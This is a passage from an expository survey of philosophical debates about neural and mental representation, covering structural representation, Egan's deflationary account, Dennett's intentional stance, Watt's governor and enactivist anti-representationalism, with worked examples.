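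Ramsey thinks a model counts as a representation. He compares two toy cars that have to get round an S-shaped bend. One has a rod that, when something pushes it inwards, turns the steering wheel the other way. The other has an S-shaped groove inside it, and as the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and steers the wheels. The rod needs only something to push it, but to explain how the second car gets round the bend, we have to mention that the groove has the same shape as the road.

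The grooved car is based on one that Cummins invented, which steers by a slit in a card. Shea points out that the shape of the card matters only because the car tracks its position by how far its wheels have turned. If it constantly detected its position and steered accordingly, it would be relying on a correlation and not using the spatial relations on the card, even though the card would look the same.

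Ramsey thinks that most neuroscience, and most work that models the mind with artificial neural networks, appeals only to detectors and dispositions, so cognitive science is drifting back towards behaviourism without noticing. Morgan replies that the tree shows only that exploiting a detector isn't enough to make it a representation. A detector could still be one for some further reason. For example, fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help them avoid extreme heat, and the same neurons may also inform the fly about where the heat is.

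*Representation Re-construed* also defends detectors, proposing that scientists ascribe representations only to systems they think of as organisms, which rules out taps. Even some supporters of structural representation reject Ramsey's exclusion of detectors. In *Madness Rather Than Method*, Miłkowski argues that his co-author Gładziejewski should not claim that only structural representations are genuine. Ramsey's examples support treating maps as the clearest case of representation, but they are a poor reason to conclude that a frog's visual system represents nothing.

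### Why correspondences are cheap

The main objection to the structural view predates the view's modern form. In the 1920s Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world, the pattern of relations among its parts. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that any collection of things has any structure you like, provided it has the right number of members. On Russell's view, then, we would know little more about the physical world than how many things it contains. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, traces the objection back at least to Newman.

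To illustrate the problem, we can assign each of four spoons in a drawer to a room of the robot's house, and call two spoons "partners" if their rooms share a door. Partnership is then a relation among the spoons that matches the doors exactly. Four spoons make six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose which pairs are partners, one for each possible arrangement of doors among four rooms. If correspondence were enough for representation, the drawer would represent every possible four-room house, and anything else with four parts.

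Correspondence also has different logical properties from representation. Everything is isomorphic to itself, but the robot's states don't represent themselves. And if the states are isomorphic to the rooms, then the rooms are isomorphic to the states, but the rooms don't represent the states.

Ramsey replies that what scientists are trying to explain determines what a structure models. If a scientist wants to explain how a rat finds its way home, the rat's internal map is a map of its surroundings, because the explanation is about those surroundings. Morgan objects that the rat's map would then not be about anything in particular until scientists studied the rat. This is a serious problem if the map is meant to have original intentionality. Morgan thinks causal relations are a better way to determine what the map is about, since the rat's surroundings shape its map and the map guides what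 the rat does there.

### Exploitation

Most defenders now answer Newman by requiring that the system exploit the correspondence. There are two parts to this.

The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. In a rat's hippocampus, processing depends on whether one cell tends to activate another but, as Shea notes, not on the colour of the cell bodies. If cells for nearby places happened to have similar shades, an anatomist could use the colours to work out distances, but nothing in the rat's brain responds to them. The spoons also fail this condition, because no process in the drawer depends on which of them are partners.

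Shea also requires the sensitivity to be systematic, so that the same relation has the same kind of effect wherever it occurs. And the relation must exist independently of how later stages react. Otherwise "gets a similar reaction" would be a relation among the states, and a list of responses could count as a map.

The system's success must also depend on how closely its internal structure matches the world. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski explain this dependence using James Woodward's theory of causation, on which one variable causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. On their account, then, intervening on how close the match is would change how well the system performs.

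The internal structure alone doesn't explain the robot's success, even though we can't alter the match between the links and the doors without altering either the robot or the house. Changing the links changes only what the robot does, and whether this counts as success depends on the house. Suppose that builders brick up the door between the hall and the bedroom. The damaged robot now takes the best available route, while the intact one drives into the new wall. Neither robot's links have changed, but the damaged robot's links are now the ones that match the doors.

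A closer match between a representation and the world isn't always better. A very detailed map takes longer to build and search, and a statistical model that fits past data too closely predicts new data badly. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski therefore claim only that a closer match improves success up to some point.

These conditions rule out some cases that look like representations of this kind. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Shea observes that we could order the calls by how high off the ground each predator usually is, but the monkeys don't compare one call with another, so this ordering is useless to them. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, so their layout resembles a map. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, points out that this layout may exist only to save energy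 by keeping connections short. If so, moving the cells while preserving their connections would not impair vision. A map-like pattern in a brain scan is therefore weak evidence that the brain is using a map.

Exploitation also explains why a useful correspondence takes work to create. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before anyone surveyed the country. But the Survey of India was a great achievement because it produced maps on which visible distances matched distances on the ground that mattered to people.

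### Whether detectors are structural representations too

Morgan's main argument against Ramsey is that detectors and structural representations are not distinct categories. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, so relations among its shapes correspond to relations among temperatures, and the thermostat depends on the strip to work. The strip therefore seems to be both a detector and a structural representation.

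Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply by imagining a thermostat whose shapes are rearranged so that the shape for 33 degrees is closer to the shape for 17 degrees than to the shape for 34. The change makes no difference as long as each shape still occurs at its own temperature and sets the furnace correctly, because the thermostat doesn't use the relations among the shapes. The four-room robot, by contrast, follows the links when it plans, so rearranging them changes its route.

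Artiga accepts that some detectors fail this test but doubts that passing it requires anything like a map. Bees learn to associate a flower's colour with nectar, and the strength of the association is useful because the colour and the nectar do occur together. If a child paints the flowers pink, bees that learn to look for pink will do badly once the paint is gone. The bees' success depends on a match between an internal relation and an external one, but the mechanism could be just two connected detectors.

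Defenders might add further conditions, such as a component that responds to the internal relation, a variety of operations on the states, or offline use, in which the process runs without current input from the thing it concerns. A rat planning a route appears to satisfy all of these. But Artiga suspects that the added conditions are what make such cases seem representational. Planning a route looks like representation because it concerns something absent. The correspondence may have little to do with it, since simple detectors have correspondences too.

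Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also emphasise control from within. The street controls the turns of a commuter who goes left on seeing the church, whereas the turns of a visitor following satellite navigation depend partly on what the device contains. But they say that inner control isn't enough without a correspondence, and this seems to be the right reply to Artiga. If the robot's links had nothing to do with the doors, it could run through imaginary routes without ever planning a useful one. Offline use may make the robot's states stand-ins for absent rooms, but the match between links and doors is still needed to explain why acting on those states gets the robot to its charger.

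Morgan also objects that structural representations are not distinctively mental, because even plants have them. This is a problem only for someone who hoped that a theory of representation would also explain what makes a state mental.

### Predictive processing

According to predictive processing, a theory in cognitive science, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions fail. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, describe a hierarchy of internal models. Each model sends predictions to the level below, and the lowest predicts the activity of the sense organs. The difference between the predicted and actual activity, called the prediction error, travels back up. A model that receives an error adjusts its hypothesis to account for it and passes any remaining error up. Low levels deal with fine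 detail over short times, and higher levels with slower, broader patterns, such as how a friend's mood changes after the birth of a first child.

The brain can also reduce error by acting. It predicts the bodily sensations that a movement would cause, then makes the movement so that the prediction comes true. Pain and Mann give the example of waking at night and seeing a sinister figure in the corner. The hypothesis that someone is there accounts well for the dark shape. You turn on the light, and the new input doesn't fit that hypothesis. The hypothesis that there are clothes on a chair leaves less error, so the brain settles on it and you see clothes.

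Together these models make up a generative model, so called because it can generate the input it predicts. To predict well, it needs parts that stand for the hidden causes of its input, such as people and chairs, and connections among those parts that match how the causes affect one another and the senses. Gładziejewski and others therefore argue that a generative model represents the world by sharing its causal and probabilistic structure. Both conditions for exploitation seem to hold, because the predictions result from the model's internal connections and come true only to the extent that those connections match the world. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think that detectors also matter. The senses respond to what is really there, and without them nothing would correct the model if it stopped matching the world.

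All this depends on the brain working as the theory describes, and Pain and Mann are themselves sceptical of the most sweeping versions, in which the theory explains every mental process. Low prediction error also doesn't guarantee a good match, since different causes can produce the same input, as the figure and the clothes did until the light came on.

### Whether content rests on structure or function

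Pain and Mann accept that the models in the hierarchy get their content from structure, but they apply Millikan's theory to the signals that pass between the levels. Those signals seem more like the beaver's tail slap, which one animal produces and another acts on. On this account, a prediction represents a state of the world, and a prediction error represents how far that state differs from what the model predicted.

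Even the content of a map can't come from structure alone. In the four-room example, the study and the bedroom each have a door to the hall and a door to each other. If we assign *s* to the bedroom and *b* to the study, the links still match the doors. Two of the 24 ways to pair the four states with the four rooms preserve every door, and the links alone don't determine which is right. We need to add that *s* becomes active when the robot is in the study, and that the robot relies on this. A house next door with the same floor plan would also match, but the robot's states are not about that house because the robot has never been there.

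Shea draws a similar distinction for the rat. What each cell correlates with, and how the rat uses that correlation, determine which place the cell represents. The structure represents that two places are close together. But he allows that structure can sometimes determine which place a cell represents too. If a new cell that had never responded to a location became connected to cells that had, it would represent a place through those connections, much as an unlabelled dot on a map represents a spot by its distance from the towns.

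Error also requires something besides structure. When we cut the link between *h* and *b*, the robot's states exactly matched a different house, one with no door between the hall and the bedroom. If a structure represented whatever it matched best, the damaged map would be a correct map of that other house, and the robot would have made no mistake. To account for error, Cummins distinguished a representation's content, which he thought its structure determines, from its target, which is what the system applies it to on a given occasion. He explained targets by function. The damaged map represents a house without the door, but the robot applies it to a house with one, and this mismatch is the error.

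So the structural view needs function, or at least some causal tie to the world, to determine what a map is about. But it also helps explain success at a new task, which a history of past successes can't explain by itself. Suppose the robot learned about each of the four doors separately and has never travelled from the kitchen to the bedroom. It can still make the trip correctly at the first attempt, because the links in its map match the doors along the way.

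## The view that content is assigned by whoever explains the system

Neander and Shea disagree about whether the frog's state R represents a small, dark, moving thing or a fly. Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University, thinks that both descriptions are acceptable and that no further fact would make only one of them right. A biologist who wants to explain the frog's place in the pond's ecosystem will probably say that R represents flies. One who wants to explain how the frog stays alive might say that it represents food, and one who studies the prey-catching mechanism might say that it represents a small, dark, moving thing.

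Egan defends this view in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* condenses it into three claims. The first is that calling a neural state a representation doesn't mean that a special relation connects it to what it represents. The second is that a state's content isn't essential to it, so a state of the same kind could have had a different content or none. The third is that people always attribute content for a practical purpose, such as making an explanation easier to follow. She calls such an attribution a gloss, meaning an informal characterisation of something that a theory describes in other terms.

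The explainer can't assign just any content. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, considers someone who interprets a system's states as representing stock prices. The interpretation is justified only if the states follow the market, which requires a causal connection between the two. Egan also thinks that vehicles are as real as genes. She denies only that facts about causes, functions or structure are enough to determine a single content.

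### Marr's edge detector

Egan's main example comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) treats early vision as a series of computations. One of the first steps is a filter that takes the brightness at each point of the retinal image and computes

∇²(G ∗ I)

Here, I is the image and G ∗ I is the image after a Gaussian blur, which averages each point with its neighbours and gives the nearest ones the most weight. The operator ∇² is the Laplacian, which measures how the slope of the brightness changes from place to place. The blur removes specks of noise, and the Laplacian then changes sign where the brightness rises or falls sharply.

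We can see this in a simplified version with eight points in a row. To blur the row, we replace each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour's value. To get the output at each point, we add the two neighbouring blurred values and subtract twice the blurred value at that point.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
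| After blurring | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The output goes from positive to negative between points 4 and 5, where the brightness jumps.

Edges are not part of this calculation. Egan points out in *How to Think about Mental Content* that the same device would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or in an auditory system, where its input would come from sound. She grants that the device has "mathematical content" in any environment, since its inputs and outputs represent the numbers that the function relates. This content comes from a mapping between physical states and numbers, and doesn't require a causal or evolutionary link to the numbers.

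To explain how the filter helps people see, we have to add a fact about their surroundings. When sharp changes in brightness occur at the same place at several levels of blur, there is usually a physical boundary there. Egan counts facts like this as part of the theory, and she thinks that together with the computation they fully explain the filter's contribution to sight. In her view, when a vision scientist adds that the output represents an edge, this is a gloss that connects the mathematics with what we wanted to explain, how people see where things are.

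Egan imagines a visual mechanism, Visua, whose states vary with the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an exact physical duplicate vary with shadows instead, and tracking shadows helps the creatures there to see what is around them. A textbook for both planets would need a word such as "edgedow", which covers edges and shadows. This word is as accurate as "edge", but less useful to people on Earth. In Egan's story, a publisher uses the word and sales on Earth collapse, because readers need an appendix to work out what the mechanism does for them.

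The view can also account for error. In poor light, the filter might respond to a shadow that the person then takes for the edge of a step. The filter has correctly computed the same function as always. We say that it misrepresented the shadow because we want to explain how people see where things are, and this time the computation wasn't enough for the person to do so. The standard of correctness therefore depends on which task the theorist wants to explain, much as it does at Level 2 of Baker and colleagues' scheme.

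### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett had earlier reached a related position by thinking about behaviour. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) explains that Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, as we would for a rock sliding down a slope. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its designer intended, which is how most of us deal with computers. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it could perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then we predict that it will do whatever makes sense for an agent with those beliefs and desires.

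For example, suppose a hungry rat has found food in the left arm of a maze several times. From the intentional stance, we predict it will turn left. If we move the food while the rat is away, we still predict a left turn, because the rat has had no chance to find out.

According to Dennett, if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, the system really has beliefs. He called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but said we can detect it only by using the strategy and confirm it only by the strategy's success. Martians who could predict every human movement from physics wouldn't need to think of us as having beliefs, but they would miss a real pattern if they never noticed how our movements fit together as the pursuit of goals.

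Egan distinguishes her view from this kind of interpretivism. Dennett's test applies to the behaviour of a whole system, and the system can pass it whatever goes on inside. Egan starts with inner vehicles, which have their causes and effects regardless of how anyone interprets them. Suppose one program plays tic-tac-toe from a stored table of moves, while another works out its moves on an internal board. If they play alike, we can predict both by supposing they want to win and believe that the corner is free. But their vehicles and algorithms differ, so Egan would explain their play differently.

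The difference also matters for prediction. In a comment on jbkjr's summary, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that the intentional stance may have worked in every situation so far without giving us any reason to trust it in a very different one. jbkjr agrees that we would need further assumptions about how the system works inside. So we have practical reasons to look for vehicles even if we think, like Dennett, that patterns in behaviour are enough for belief.

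### What scientists gain by talking of representation

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond asks what the notion of representation helps neuroscientists do, rather than what representation is. He answers that it lets them use the structure of one thing as a model of another. For example, you could describe a computer found on a beach entirely in terms of voltages, but you would probably understand it sooner if you thought of the voltages as 1s and 0s and looked for circuits that behave like logical operations.

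Neuroscientists use the environment in a similar way. As Richmond puts it, the environment models the brain. Suppose a mouse leaves its nest, runs 3 metres east and then 4 metres north, and returns by the shortest route, a straight line of 5 metres. If it reliably finds such shortcuts, the geometry that relates its outward path to the way home is also a rough model of its brain, which takes in distances and directions and produces a route. Researchers can then look for a more detailed process that would give the same result, such as keeping a running total of the distance travelled in each direction.

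Talk of misrepresentation is also useful on this view. The mouse will sometimes run the wrong way because it is tired or distracted, and a model that included every such run would be too complicated to explain much. Calling those runs errors tells readers that the explainer has left them out of the model, just as mineralogists call some crystals imperfect. Other errors should be included. Our tendency to see faces in electrical outlets, for example, reveals something about how we recognise faces.

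Richmond doesn't deny that neural representations exist. He compares them with trees, a category so varied that its members may share no defining feature. An ecologist can still correctly explain a fall in fish numbers by a loss of trees. Similarly, he thinks neuroscientists can settle disputes about what a brain area represents by asking which model works best. For example, place cell activity correlates with both a mouse's location and the direction it is about to turn. But the second correlation arises only because mice tend to move to one side before a turn, so a model based on location is enough.

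In *Evaluating Neural Representations*, Chirimuuta argues that the main benefit of describing neurons as representing things is simplicity. A neuron in the visual cortex fires because other neurons activated it, and the causes run back through the retina to the light and the object that reflected it. Researchers who study how the brain guides action care mostly about the object. By saying that the neuron represents an edge, they can leave out the steps in between. Biologists do something similar when they explain a warbler's migration by the food at its destination and skip the hormones that make it set off. Chirimuuta leaves open whether neural representations really exist.

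### Whether content does explanatory work

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standards but argues that some research meets them. By those standards, content is part of a theory only if scientists use it to tell neural states apart and something besides their convenience determines it. His example is a 2017 experiment in which Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded from cells in macaques that respond to faces. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape, such as the height of the eyes, and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. They modelled each cell with its own list of 50 weights. The cell's response depended on the dot product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results.

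Some cells gave most weight to shape and others to appearance. Both kinds computed a dot product, so Heemskerk argues that the mathematical function can't distinguish them. Chang and Tsao told them apart by their content.

This argument isn't convincing. If a face had just two numbers, 3 for shape and 2 for appearance, a cell with weights of 1 and 0 would output 3, and a cell with weights of 0 and 1 would output 2. These are different functions, even though both are dot products. Heemskerk anticipates this objection and replies that the weights tell us little about face recognition until we know which features of faces they apply to. But Egan already includes correlations with outside features in the theory. She had given a similar answer to the philosopher William Bechtel, who argued that research on place cells aims to discover what the cells represent. She thinks the research's achievement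 is to find out which locations make a cell fire and how its firing affects behaviour, and that adding that the cell represents the location is a convenience.

Heemskerk's argument about decoding is stronger. Researchers can often extract more information from a neuron than the rest of the brain can, so he restricts content to features that the system can both detect and decode. Suppose that a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 for blue, but the cells it feeds respond the same way to any rate of 50 or above. A researcher could use the neuron to tell the colours apart, but the rest of the system could not. On Heemskerk's proposal, the neuron doesn't represent the difference, however useful it would be to say that it does.

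This rules out many contents without appealing to anyone's interests, but it is harder to apply to the monkeys. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the activity of about 200 cells, but Heemskerk acknowledges that it takes further tests to show that the monkeys' brains decode the cells in the same way. He also agrees with Egan that it is a gloss to say the cells represent *faces*. His reason is that Chang and Tsao define "shape" precisely but use "face" in its ordinary sense.

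### Whether vehicles can be real if content is a gloss

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that Egan can't treat vehicles and content so differently. To find a vehicle, researchers look for neural activity that correlates with something like the start of a signal, and provisionally take the activity to represent it. As they learn more, they may decide that the vehicle is the timing of a cell's firing rather than its rate, or the activity of a whole population. Mace and Roskies think that if ideas about content guide this search throughout, leaving content out of the theory is just a verbal manoeuvre.

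In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that researchers correlate neural activity with a stimulus or a piece of behaviour. The correlation is part of the theory and helps determine content, but it isn't content, because the theorist's goals also help determine content. She adds that a guess about content can help scientists discover a vehicle without being part of the finished theory. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what makes one way of dividing brain activity into vehicles correct when several would fit.

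In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir raises a related problem about an electronic gate. The gate's output voltage is high when at least one of its two inputs is high. The logical function it computes depends on which voltage we read as 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading high as 1 | Reading low as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | High | 0, 1 gives 1 | 1, 0 gives 0 |
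| High, low | High | 1, 0 gives 1 | 0, 1 gives 0 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The first reading makes it an OR gate, and the second an AND gate. The gate might help control a robot arm, with inputs from sensors on the left and right of the grip. If high voltage signals pressure, the gate detects pressure on either side, and OR explains how the arm moves. If low voltage signals pressure, the gate detects pressure on both sides, and AND explains how the arm moves. Since the gate is the same in both cases, something outside it must determine which function it computes. Shagrir thinks this is what the voltages represent. If so, even the mathematical part of Egan's theory depends on the kind of content she calls a gloss.

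A defender of Egan could say that the gate's connections to the sensors and the arm determine which function it computes, and that we can describe those connections without mentioning content. But then the function that a circuit computes would depend on its surroundings. That is hard to reconcile with Egan's claim that Marr's filter would compute the same function in any world, whether it served sight or hearing.

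### Whether the frog supports the view

In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) doubts that Egan's conclusion follows from cases like the frog's. Even if we can't say exactly what an animal's neurons represent, they could still represent something, and what they represent need not depend on our interests. Bergman's comparison of R with the vague word "bald" shows how this is possible.

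Orlandi also thinks that Egan begs the question when she says that the same kind of state could have had a different content. A filter in the auditory system might compute the same function as Marr's, but it is open to dispute whether its states are of the same kind as the visual ones. The same sort of barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, and these count as different kinds of instrument if we classify them by what they are for rather than how they work. A defender of teleosemantics will prefer to classify neural states by what they are for, in which case their content may well be essential to them.

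Another objection concerns Egan's treatment of everyday beliefs, which she compares to temperatures. When we say that a room is at 20 degrees, we use a number to pick out a physical state that isn't itself a number. On her view, we likewise use the sentence "it is raining" to pick out the state that makes a person take an umbrella. Orlandi asks why this sentence picks out a state that leads to rain-related behaviour and not one that leads to uncontrollable laughter. A realist can answer that the person has a representation of rain.

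Egan could answer that rain normally causes the state and that the state causes behaviour suited to rain. But Dretske and Millikan build their theories of content from facts of this kind. The two sides can therefore agree about much of what happens in the brain and still disagree about whether those facts determine what a state represents.

Glosses also have content. When a biologist says that R represents flies, the biologist is thinking about flies. If all content came from glosses, that thought would need a gloss too, and so would the thought behind the second gloss. Egan answers that science can explain in purely causal terms how people think about flies, and that the explanation will then no longer need the notion of content, just as biology no longer needs the idea of a special life force.

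Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, objects that if scientific explanations deal only in causes, the fact that they leave out content is no evidence against the content we attribute when we give and ask for reasons. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta* that we don't have to choose between science and common sense, and that she rejects only philosophical theories that mix the two badly. This makes her view of neuroscience easier to accept, but it doesn't explain why the biologist's thought is about flies, unless the answer is another interpretation.

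### A fact or a choice of description

If Egan is right, whether an agent is modelling its world is partly a matter of fact and partly a choice of description. The robot in the four-room house has internal states, the links between them match the doors, and the robot relies on this match to reach its charger. All of this is true however we describe the robot. But if every gap wide enough for the robot in the house is a door, we can choose to say that a link represents a door or that it represents such a gap.

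For Dennett, the factual part is whether we can predict what the robot does by treating it as having beliefs about the house. On this test, a robot can get around successfully without having a model of the house. Suppose a second robot does just as well by following a separate stored route for each trip. If a door closes and both robots bump into it, the robot with the map can remove one link and replan every trip that went through the door, while the other has to relearn each of those trips. With enough observations, someone could therefore distinguish the robots by their behaviour alone.

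Richmond would ask how much the plan of the house helps us understand the robot's inner workings. A steam engine's governor has weighted arms that rise as the engine speeds up and close a valve to slow it down. We could say the arms represent the engine's speed, but we can understand the governor perfectly well without saying so. It would be much harder to explain the robot's routes without mentioning the rooms.

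Our choice of description matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose someone hangs a heavy curtain across the doorway between the hall and the bedroom, and the robot gets stuck in it. The link between *h* and *b* is still correct if it represents a door, but it is now mistaken if it represents a way through. On Egan's view, nothing about the robot determines which one the link represents, but "a way through" is the better choice for explaining why the robot never reached its charger.

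## The view that behaviour can be explained without representations

Egan keeps talk of representation in neuroscience because it is convenient. Anti-representationalists want to do without it, at least when explaining much of what animals and people do. Their original example is the centrifugal governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine.

### Watt's governor

A steam engine drives machinery through a flywheel, which has to turn at a steady speed even when the load or the boiler pressure changes. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Timothy van Gelder first imagines a computer controlling the speed. It would measure the wheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change needed, adjust the valve and start again. At each step it would work on numbers that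 stand for something in the engine.

James Watt's solution was simpler. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms with a metal ball on the end of each. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing. A linkage joins them to the steam valve, so that rising arms partly close it and falling arms open it. Van Gelder describes the arms with this equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

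Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the speed of the engine, and n is the gearing, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning. The second is the pull of gravity (g) on arms of length l, and the third is friction at the hinges, which stops the arms from swinging up and down for ever.

When the arms are raised and steady, both derivatives are zero and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms half a metre long would settle at about 60 degrees if the spindle turned once a second, and about 70 degrees at 1.2 turns a second. Each steady angle corresponds to one speed, so one might say that the angle represents the speed.

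Van Gelder thinks it is a mistake to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. Suppose someone disconnects a few looms and the spindle speeds up from 1 turn a second to 1.2. The arms start to rise from 60 degrees towards 70, the angle that matches the new speed, but they close the valve as they rise, and the engine slows down before they get there. So the angle matches the speed only when nothing is changing. The equation for the arms contains the engine's speed, and a second equation, which van Gelder only outlines, makes the speed depend on the valve and therefore on the arms. The angle and the speed are each always "both determined by, and determining" the other. He concludes that "standing for" is too simple a relation to describe this, and that differential equations describe it properly. He adds that standard explanations of the governor never mention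 representations.

In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), Bechtel replies that these explanations rely on the idea of representation even if they don't use the word. A valve can't respond directly to the flywheel's speed, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that could move a valve. Anyone who doesn't see this won't understand why the device works. The delay doesn't prevent the arms from representing speed, because a representation can be late and slightly wrong. A thermometer carried into the snow takes a while to catch up, but it still registers temperature.

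Bechtel also sees no reason why a state can't stand for something it helps to change. He seems right, because otherwise a person's perception of a cup couldn't represent the cup's position while guiding the hand that moves it.

It is less clear that the arms represent anything. Ramsey would group them with the sensor in the automatic tap. If a hinge rusts and the arms stick at 60 degrees, the engine races. "The arms are stuck, so the valve stays open" explains the accident just as well as saying that the arms misrepresent the speed. Bechtel's standard may also be too easy to meet. As he notes, biochemists treat the availability of a molecule called ADP as carrying information that a cell needs more energy, and fermentation continues or stops depending on that availability. If using information in this way is enough for representation, yeast represents its own need for energy.

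Even if the governor has no representations, it shows only that a system can control something well without them. Describing a system with differential equations doesn't rule out representations either. Van Gelder and Robert Port allowed in 1995 that the states and trajectories of a dynamical system can represent things. The case against representations therefore has to come from particular kinds of behaviour.

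### Robots and wagging fingers

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at MIT built robots with no central model of their surroundings. Each had several simple control systems that connected sensors to motors, for tasks such as avoiding obstacles and wandering about. A robot called Herbert collected empty drink cans from offices. The system that drove it up to a can sent no message to the arm. The arm began to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the fingers closed when something broke a beam of light between them. Brooks concluded that a robot can use the world itself as a model, by sensing it again whenever it has to act.

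Anthony Chemero, in *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009), extends the dynamical approach to people. One of his main examples is a model that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. People who wag their two index fingers slowly can comfortably move them in phase, with matching muscles contracting together, or in antiphase, with matching muscles taking turns. If they start in antiphase and speed up, they suddenly switch to moving in phase. If they then slow down, they don't switch back. The model describes how φ, the phase difference between the fingers, changes:

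dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

In phase, φ is 0 degrees, and in antiphase it is 180. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Near antiphase, a small disturbance ε changes at a rate of (a − 4b)ε, so it dies away only if b/a is greater than 1/4. Below that value, it grows until the fingers are in phase. Near the in-phase pattern, the rate is −(a + 4b)ε, so disturbances die away at any speed. This explains why the fingers switch from antiphase to in phase as they speed up, and why they don't switch back when they slow down.

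Chemero argues that once we have equations like this, saying that one part of the system represents another doesn't help us predict anything more. That is fair for the fingers, but the equation describes the pattern, not how the nervous system produces it. Bechtel compares some dynamical explanations with deriving the temperature of a gas from its pressure and volume. He thinks they complement explanations in terms of a system's parts. So one can accept the equation and still ask whether the parts that link the fingers represent anything.

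### Whether covariation adds up to content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin raise a more general objection in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). Enactivists hold that cognition consists in an organism's interaction with its surroundings. Hutto and Myin accept that people who have mastered a language have thoughts with content, but deny that basic minds do. Basic minds, in their sense, include the minds of animals and infants and much of adult perception and skill.

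Naturalistic theories of content usually start from information in Dretske's sense, which is a kind of covariation. The rings of a tree covary with its age, for example, and nothing about this is mysterious. Hutto and Myin argue that covariation is not enough for content, because a content has conditions under which it is true or accurate, and the rings are neither true nor false of the tree. A theorist could suppose that brains pick up a richer kind of information that already has content, but this would assume what the theory was meant to explain. Hutto and Myin call the missing explanation the Hard Problem of Content.

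Hutto and Myin think that adding functions, as teleosemantics does, doesn't supply content either. Evolution can explain why the frog's response is directed at flies, and why snapping at a pellet is a failure. But a heart that stops pumping also fails at its function without misrepresenting anything. On their view, we can explain how the frog's snap is aimed at something and can miss without bringing in content that is true or false. This would also end the long argument over whether the frog's state R means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing".

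Jacobson makes a related complaint about similarity in *Anxiety about the internal*. She thinks neuroscientists use "representation" in an old sense, in which a paint sample represents the colour of her study. The sample has the colour but isn't about the study. She adds that similarity comes in degrees, whereas a belief is true or false. A reader of her post answered that accuracy comes in degrees too. A toddler's blocky toy is a less accurate model of an aeroplane than a hobbyist's kit, and accuracy conditions are arguably a kind of content.

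Jacobson also argues that the history teleosemantics appeals to adds nothing to the causes at work now. We can trace the path from the frog's eye to its tongue without knowing how frogs evolved. She gives the analogy of a birthday cake that gives someone a rash. The ingredients caused the rash, and the cake's being a perfect gift, which depends on its social setting, played no part. Dretske could reply that history is still a cause, because it structured the animal that now acts.

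The comparison with the heart is a good argument against representation in simple detectors, but a weaker one against representation in maps. We could compare the damaged four-room robot's links with the doors to work out which trips it would get wrong. A failing heart has no internal structure that matches its surroundings in some places and not in others. Hutto and Myin could still deny that the links have content, because they aren't true or false in the way that sentences are. The dispute is then partly about how much the word "content" requires.

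Hutto and Myin also have to explain how creatures whose minds had no content developed language. They think content arose from social practices in which people hold one another to standards of correctness. A critic will ask how people could correct a false claim before any of them could think it was false.

Hutto, Myin and two co-authors also deny that computation is the explanatory basis of cognition. This puts them further from mainstream cognitive science than Egan, who removes content from the theory but keeps computation.

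### The metaphor of the neural code

Neuroscientists often say that a neuron encodes some feature of the world. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, objects that such a code depends on details of the experiment that the neuron's activity doesn't carry. For example, if an experimenter shines equally intense lights of different wavelengths at a cone cell in the eye, its response varies with the wavelength, and over a suitable range the experimenter can work out the wavelength from the response. But a dim light at the wavelength the cone is most sensitive to can have the same effect as a bright light at another. Outside the experiment, where intensity varies, the wavelength can't be worked out from a single cone's response.

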